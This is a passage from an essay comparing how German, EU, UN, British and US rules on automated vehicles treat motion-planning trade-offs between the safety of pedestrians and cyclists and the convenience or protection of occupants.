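Anyone can download the code for the Munich planner and Li and Okhrin's planner. Companies that run cars on public roads don't appear to publish anything comparable. Mobileye's formula is public, but it doesn't show which braking assumptions a particular car uses. Geisslinger notes that Waymo and Cruise published reports on how they approach safety, largely voluntarily, and suggests requiring companies to also disclose how they handle ethical choices.

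Companies would object to disclosure because competitors could copy their software. That is a reasonable objection to publishing all of the code, but a much weaker one to publishing a cap on risk or the weight given to a cyclist's injury relative to a minute of a passenger's time. A regulator could also see these numbers in confidence. Some planners trained with machine learning, though, have no such numbers to disclose.

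Geisslinger therefore also suggests testing how cars behave. In some of the 2,000 scenarios, the paths that scored best on the average-risk, equality and worst-off terms were more than 10 metres apart after only two seconds. Regulators could collect scenarios like these, add others in which a selfish planner would choose differently from an impartial one, and see what each company's car does. They would have to keep some of the scenarios secret, because a company that knew them all could train its cars to pass the test and drive differently everywhere else.

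## What laws and official guidelines require

Some traffic rules already give regulators a pass-or-fail standard for testing how self-driving cars treat cyclists. German law requires drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, and Britain's Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. A car that keeps to these distances can't pass closer to a cyclist to save its occupant a few seconds or to stay clear of a lorry.

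Most of a motion planner's choices have no such number. For those, lawmakers rely mainly on two phrases: a self-driving car must pose no "unreasonable risk" and be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" driver. How far either phrase protects people outside the car depends on the surrounding wording and on whether it is legally binding.

### Germany's ethics code and the 2021 Act

In June 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published 20 non-binding rules for automated driving. The commission said self-driving cars should be licensed only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers, a condition it called "a positive balance of risks". A city where yearly deaths fell from 100 to 60 would meet that condition even if five more pedestrians died each year than before.

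The commission also asked engineers to make the cars drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". Taken literally, this forbids putting pedestrians at any extra risk for the occupants' convenience, even by driving slightly faster, because a slower car nearly always poses less risk. The commission is very unlikely to have wanted cars to crawl, since it counted better mobility among the benefits of the technology. Still, a company would struggle to justify under this wording a car that drove past a row of parked vans at 50 km/h to save five seconds.

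On protection trades, the commission wrote that "those parties involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved ..." Kauppinen's argument for putting more of the danger on a car's user rests on much the same idea, and in both cases it is unclear whether a cyclist in traffic counts as involved. The word "sacrifice" also fits a car that swerves into a bystander better than one that moves 20 cm towards a cyclist and almost always hits nobody. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce injuries could be justified, which would support moving towards the lorry rather than the cyclist when the car is in the gap between them.

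Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 is binding but adopts only part of the code. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, the Act requires engineers to design a car's accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life first. If lives are at stake whatever it does, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

None of these requirements repeats the commission's rule about uninvolved people. A planner that gave its occupant's risk four times the weight of other people's might not break them, since being in the car isn't a personal characteristic like age or sex. The duty to reduce harm doesn't clearly prevent this either. Hölzer warns that a system built to minimise the number of crashes could shift danger from occupants to vulnerable road users.

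The Act limits trading other people's safety for occupants' convenience mainly through traffic law. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, and a remote human supervisor can then approve a way to continue. A car behind a cyclist on a road with double lines can continue legally by following the cyclist, so a late passenger would have to wait. The Act's traffic-law requirement would not stop the car from moving into a close but legal gap in front of another car.

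Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who criticised the Munich planner for taking ethical principles out of context, argue in a 2025 book that "regulation needs to talk to code". Machines need more precise instructions than people do, including instructions about probabilities. For example, the German duty to reduce harm doesn't specify whether engineers should minimise total harm, spread it evenly or protect the worst-off person, and those choices produced very different injuries in the Munich simulations.

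Paulo and Kirchmair want public opinion to help fill such gaps, with human rights deciding the matter when opinion and moral theory leave the answer unclear. Perhaps their most important finding, in their view, is that most people would protect the larger group in a crash. They report that 81.6 per cent of participants in one study still preferred this when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer, who reviews the book, checked the study's supplementary data and found the figures apparently reversed, with 81.6 per cent choosing equal treatment and 17.9 per cent choosing to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, public opinion gives much weaker support to a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. In any case, surveys about unavoidable crashes would be of little help in setting passing distances, where engineers most often need instruction.

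### European recommendations and a binding regulation

A European Commission expert group, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon of the bull-bar paper, made 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles in 2020. These are also only advice, but they address everyday risk more directly than most binding rules do. The group wanted self-driving cars to put no category of road user in more danger than conventional cars do. The invented city fails that condition because more pedestrians die.

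The group also recommended that cars "redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users", for instance by slowing down around pedestrians and cyclists. This could cost occupants time, and it could also reduce their protection, because giving a cyclist more room may leave less on the occupant's side. The group did not rank potential victims of unavoidable crashes. It would accept a car's behaviour in such a crash if it followed from the way the car always distributes risk, provided that engineers had aimed for safer roads and more equality between kinds of road user.

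Manufacturers must comply with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently amended in March 2026. It covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Under the 2022 text, a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if "the overall level of risk" to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a human-driven vehicle doing a similar job in similar conditions.

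The result depends on how officials interpret "overall." If they add everyone's risk together, the invented city's fleet poses no unreasonable risk, because 60 deaths are fewer than 100. If they check occupants and other road users separately, they could still miss the harm to pedestrians. Suppose deaths among people in other vehicles fall from 40 to 15 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 25. Deaths among "other road users" then fall from 60 to 40, so the fleet passes this check too.

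The definition also compares the car with a human driver rather than with the same car on a slower setting. A fleet that is far safer than human drivers could therefore give up some of that safety to drive faster without its risk becoming unreasonable under the definition. For convenience trades, this legal definition has the same effect as the offset argument.

Other clauses are stricter. In ordinary traffic, the car must obey traffic rules, drive at safe speeds, keep "appropriate distances from other road users" and give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". The last requirement must still allow some risk, since a car that always put safety ahead of travel could never drive. It may mean that the car's planning software shouldn't weigh human life against comfort and progress as just another factor, but the European Commission doesn't explain how a company should implement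 this in a cost function.

The wording on trading occupants' safety against other people's is unusually plain. The protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". A car that steered into a cyclist to save its occupant would break this rule, and so would planning software that weighted the occupant's life more heavily. But the clause appears among the requirements for emergencies, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to a car's usual position in the lane, where no collision is imminent. That would be a poor reading of the clause's purpose, since a small shift repeated over millions of trips can kill as many people outside the car as a rare swerve. The clause also doesn't require giving priority to people outside the car, as Kauppinen defends, because equal treatment satisfies it.

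Under the regulation, driverless shuttles with standing passengers must keep their acceleration and braking below 2.4 metres per second squared, unless traffic rules specify otherwise, so that nobody falls over. This limit can conflict with the safety of people outside. Suppose a shuttle is doing 25 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, and it takes half a second to react. Braking at the limit, it would hit the pedestrian at nearly 19 km/h. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it in time but might throw a passenger to the floor. The Commission allows harder braking in an emergency, depending on the risks to both, but leaves the manufacturer to decide how to weigh injuries to passengers against preventing a collision.

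Manufacturers also set the criteria by which officials judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must take account of crash data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology, but they choose the targets. Each car must keep an onboard record of collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and some lane changes, but the record has no entry for passing a cyclist too closely. An inspector who relied on it could therefore miss that a car was putting cyclists at risk for its occupants' benefit.

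The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, raised a related objection to the draft. It welcomed the requirement that cars anticipate danger, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, but complained that the tests didn't explicitly cover this. The omission is serious because planning software that prioritises saving time would not slow down before someone appeared.

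### The UN rules of June 2026

A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving cars in June 2026. The rules come in two nearly identical sets because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that the United States, China and Canada may each adopt, change or leave alone.

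Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect on about 30 January 2027. The treaty has 62 countries, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so at least 13 would have to object to block it. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the 62 voted in June, all in favour.

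The central requirement is that a self-driving car be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The drafters deliberately set no test score for meeting it. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring and a "safety case" than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its car is safe enough.

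Proposed guidance would let each manufacturer explain how it has worked out what a competent and careful driver would do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a company could compare its car's behaviour with a model of a reference driver or with a description of good driving, and the guidance would not presume that either method is better. Two companies could therefore win approval using different reference drivers, even if one leaves cyclists more room than the other. Under Regulation 185, a car approved in one country can be sold in the rest without further checks, so a cyclist's safety in Rome may depend on a reference driver that officials in another country accepted.

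The draft also requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", as quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a March 2026 analysis by the law firm Sidley. When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. As worded, the rule protects people outside the car as much as occupants, and it makes no exception for saving time or protecting a passenger.

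What this requires depends on what "cause" means. One proposal for the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, states that the car does not cause some collisions and cannot avoid others, such as those with people who suddenly appear in its path. That is true, but whether a collision is avoidable often depends on the speed the planner chose. A car doing 30 km/h can avoid a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, but a car doing 50 cannot. If officials start their analysis when the pedestrian appears, they will miss the risk that the car imposed on others for its occupants' convenience. To take that risk into account, they would have to ask whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past parked vans.

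The duty also concerns collisions, not risk, so it doesn't cover a car squeezing past a thousand cyclists without touching any. The competent-and-careful standard has to cover those passes, because a careful driver wouldn't make them.

Another clause forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic. A company might cite it to defend assertive driving, because a car that waits 72 seconds behind a cyclist also holds up the drivers behind it. In April 2026, the British government proposed guidance to prevent the clause from being read too broadly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal would clarify that normal interaction is allowed even when other people have to adjust their speed, as they do when a car joins from a slip road, slows for traffic lights or waits to turn. Waiting behind a cyclist seems to be the same kind of interaction. On that reading,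 the clause forbids cars from freezing in the middle of a junction, but it does not justify taking a gap that a careful driver would refuse.

Manufacturers will have to start without final guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance, at least a month after the regulation should take effect. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. These amendments could replace the imaginary driver with something more exact.

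An older UN rule, Regulation 157, is more specific about protecting occupants at other people's expense. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the human may look away but must be ready to take over. According to Hölzer, such a car may swerve to avoid a crash only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and for other road users. The swerve must not cause another collision, so the car may not save its occupant by swerving into someone else. It also must not force a driver in the next lane to brake harder than they can manage.

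Hölzer would go further and make braking the default in every imminent crash, because the software can't reliably predict what the car will meet if it leaves its path. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though the review gives a personal view. A braking default would protect cyclists and pedestrians beside the car from a sudden swerve. It can't settle how to divide risk in everyday driving, because a car passing a cyclist has to be somewhere in its lane, and no position works as a default the way braking does.

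### What the driver of an assisted car must answer for

Regulation 185 doesn't cover driver assistance, which has much looser rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which is in force, requires manufacturers to design a system to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre. When the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only helps, "without ensuring compliance with national traffic rules". The driver is responsible in both cases.

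Suppose a driver behind a cyclist on a road with double lines signals to overtake. An assisted car that changed lanes in response would not necessarily breach Regulation 171, but its designers should have prevented it from deciding to overtake by itself. The risk to the cyclist is the same in both cases. The regulation states that assistance must not harm road safety, but it relies mainly on the driver, who benefits from overtaking, to prevent the car from putting others at risk for convenience.

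That protection will weaken if the software does more by itself. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UN working party endorsed new standards in January 2026 that let assisted cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver to confirm them. The duty to follow traffic rules would then apply to more manoeuvres, which is an improvement in principle. But UNECE concedes that systems may not fully follow these rules, because they vary so much between countries, and expects the driver to compensate.

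In *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe*, ETSC doubts that drivers can override the car in time. At a pedestrian crossing, they may be too late unless they already have a foot on the brake. ETSC's main complaint is that software takes over more of the driving while the human keeps the legal responsibility. This also gives manufacturers less reason to be careful. A company can attract customers who like brisk driving by letting its system choose tight gaps, while the customers are the ones who answer to the police.

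### Britain's careful and competent driver

British criminal law used the standard of a "competent and careful driver" long before self-driving cars existed. A person commits careless driving by falling below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerous driving by falling far below it. Magistrates and juries have long judged particular manoeuvres by this standard, such as whether somebody passed a cyclist too closely, without calculating a crash rate.

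The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* bases a licensing system on the same driver. Before a vehicle may drive itself, the Secretary of State for Transport must find that it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle drives safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act therefore allows for occasional mistakes, but nothing in this wording suggests that a company may program its cars to speed or otherwise break the law when that is convenient.

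The Act also requires the minister to publish safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them. The government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles*, the consultation that closed on 9 September 2026. The minister would need to have "particular regard" to the principles when authorising a vehicle, so they would guide that decision, and breaching them would not in itself be an offence.

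Three of the drafts are the most relevant to people outside the car. Cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits. They should interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around people such as cyclists, children and disabled people. They should also improve road safety "for all", which includes "seeking to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users" and "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group".

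A requirement to "minimise" risk seems to forbid a car from taking risks for convenience, such as to save time. The government probably means something less strict, because it also wants the cars to be useful. The reference to the Highway Code may protect cyclists more in practice, because the Code advises human drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking them, although that distance is not an absolute legal minimum.

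The draft principle's wording on groups is weaker than the government's own explanation of it. Officials write in the consultation that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk. In the invented city, pedestrian deaths rise by a quarter while total deaths fall by 40 per cent. The fleet fails under the explanation, but a company could argue under the principle that five extra deaths are proportionate to 45 fewer among people in vehicles. Deleting "disproportionate" would settle the point in favour of pedestrians. The government might fear that a strict rule would catch tiny or random increases, but it could allow for those by setting a margin.

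The draft mentions occupants and other road users together and has no specific rule on whose risk comes first when a car can lower one group's risk only by raising the other's. A planner that moved the car towards a cyclist to protect its occupant would probably violate the principle about vulnerable road users, but adopting the European wording on lives inside and outside the vehicle would make this much clearer.

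The government must define careful and competent driving, and it has chosen to do so by describing behaviour. Most respondents to its earlier call for evidence, and those who attended its public workshops, described good drivers by what they do, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. Some workshop participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, would set a similar benchmark for lane-keeping systems, requiring them to drive as well as a person who qualifies to train as a driving examiner.

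Officials can test a car's behaviour before it goes on sale, which is an advantage over waiting for crash statistics. Examiners can see a car crowd a cyclist, but they can't detect a tiny added chance of a death on each trip, which matters only across a whole fleet. The fleet's record is therefore needed to check the consultation's assumption that if each car behaves carefully, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. The Act requires the minister to assess that record and report on it every year.

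The drafters considered several other principles and left them out. The most relevant is explainability, since outsiders can't object to a trade-off they can't detect. The government thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle it better. It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small for some time to show whether a company has met one. That is a good reason not to demand statistical proof of safety, but it doesn't apply to a speed limit past parked cars or a minimum distance from cyclists, which an inspector can measure immediately.

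Under one of the principles, companies that compare their cars with human drivers, or train them on human driving, should use drivers who are representative of sober, attentive and law-abiding people in Great Britain. A company could not then excuse a car for driving at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone on the grounds that it had learned to do so from ordinary traffic.

However, even a self-driving car that drove exactly like a careful and competent driver would sometimes trade some safety for convenience. Careful people drive at 50 km/h where they could drive at 40, and hardly any court would call that careless. The standard permits any trade between safety and time that a good driver makes, whether or not it is justified. Menon and Alexander argue for expecting more of decisions made at the design stage, and their argument is therefore also a reason to require more than this standard.

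### American law after the fact

No federal safety standard in the United States governs how a self-driving car drives. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the existing standards, which mostly concern equipment, and NHTSA intervenes later if it finds a defect. The legal test, set by the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, is whether a vehicle protects the public "against unreasonable risk of accidents". The Act covers pedestrians and cyclists as fully as the buyer, because they are also members of the public.

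NHTSA has already used this power against software that traded safety for convenience. Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll through stop signs, and it did so before any known crash, so NHTSA didn't have to wait for a death. The case was easy because rolling through stop signs was illegal everywhere. It would be much harder to show that a lawful following distance was a defect.

In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, says that if the United States borrows from the UN rules, it should add objective criteria to the idea of a competent and careful driver, which the organisation accepts in general but considers insufficient alone. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. Vagueness is a particular problem under American law because, as Sidley notes, federal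 vehicle standards have to be specific and objective. The firm thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that can't incorporate a global regulation only has to notify the forum of the reason.

States regulate how vehicles are driven, and they have had to adapt laws that assume a human driver. For years, California police who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket. Under a state law that took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department controls the company's permit, and its power to restrict service matters more to a company with a large fleet than a fine would, as Waymo found when the state barred it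 from freeways. The notices cover traffic violations, such as speeding, rolling stops and passing closer than the three feet that California law requires, but not legal driving that puts other road users at risk for the occupants' benefit.

Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, and an injured cyclist can sue even if the car broke no traffic rule. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the severity of that harm.

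Under the formula, the precaution on the 10 km trip is to drive at 50 km/h instead of 55. Driving slower takes 36 cents' worth of the passenger's time and prevents expected harm worth 30 cents, so the faster trip isn't negligent. If the baseline is 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres, the expected harm rises to 45 cents, and the faster trip is negligent. American juries seldom do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the jurors' reasoning may be closer to Keating's view that serious injury outweighs mere benefits.

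The injured person can also bring a product liability claim. In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its absence makes the product unsafe. For most products, the claimant has to imagine that alternative, but a self-driving car may already contain it as a slower setting that the company chose not to use. The company would then find it hard to argue that the safer design was impractical.

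Both routes are weak because causation is hard to prove. In the earlier example, a fleet's faster setting adds ten deaths to the 50 that would happen anyway. Each of the 60 families can show only a one-in-six chance that the setting caused their relative's death. Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so on the statistics alone, all 60 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for ten deaths that it certainly caused. Data from the car can help some families prove their claims, for example if the log shows that the car would have stopped in time from 50 km/h. The duty to record and hand over such data may therefore protect pedestrians as much as any definition of reasonable care.

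### Whether "unreasonable risk" answers the question

The instruments differ more in force and reach than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | Does it reach convenience trades? | Does it reach protection trades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code | Advice | Yes, by asking for defensive driving | Yes, at least in crashes |
| German Act of 2021 | Binding | Mainly those that break traffic law | Not clearly |
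| EU expert group | Advice | Yes | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for approval | Those that break traffic rules, and perhaps others | Yes in emergencies, otherwise unclear |
| UN Regulation 185 | Should bind from about 30 January 2027 | Those a careful driver wouldn't make | Those that cause a collision or that a careful driver wouldn't make |
| UN global technical regulation | Template for national rules | As above, if a country adopts it | As above, if a country adopts it |
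| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | Binding where countries apply it | Partly, but the driver answers for them | Partly, but the driver answers for them |
| British draft principles | Draft guidance for authorisation | Yes, if "minimise" means what it says | Only through general duties to outsiders |
| US defect law | Binding, mostly after sale | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
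| US negligence and product liability | Binding, after an injury | Yes, if the victim can prove the cause | Yes, if the victim can prove the cause |

The European Union comes closest to settling what counts as an unreasonable risk. Its definition can help decide whether a city should allow self-driving cars at all. It can't help decide whether saving a passenger a minute justifies the extra danger of driving faster, because the same car passes the EU's test at either speed.

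Elsewhere, the phrase mostly leaves the question for others to decide. Calling a risk unreasonable means that the reasons for imposing it aren't good enough, which is also how Hansson describes a right that good reasons can override. A supporter of cost-benefit analysis could call the faster trip reasonable and Endörfer could call it unreasonable, and both would be using the word correctly. A contractualist who follows Scanlon would need a theory of what people may reasonably reject before the word could help.

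Leaving regulators and courts to decide what is reasonable has some value. Regulators can demand data that pedestrians will never see, and courts have to give reasons that later courts can use. Over decades, judges and juries have done much to define "careful" driving this way, but they did so by judging one driver's conduct at a time. The weights in a self-driving car's planning software affect millions of trips before anyone is hurt. The manufacturer, which gains from putting others at risk for its occupants' benefit, also makes the first judgement about what is reasonable when it writes its acceptance criteria or safety case.

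Numerical limits, such as a minimum distance from cyclists or a maximum speed past parked vans, would leave less room for judgement about what is "unreasonable". Any number will be wrong on some streets, and a car's planning software might leave only the minimum distance even when more is needed. A lawmaker could address both problems by also keeping the general duty, so that a car must leave at least 1.5 metres, and more if a cyclist is wobbling. But to choose 1.5 metres over 1.2, the lawmaker must decide how much delay to accept for the added safety, and the word "unreasonable" doesn't settle that.
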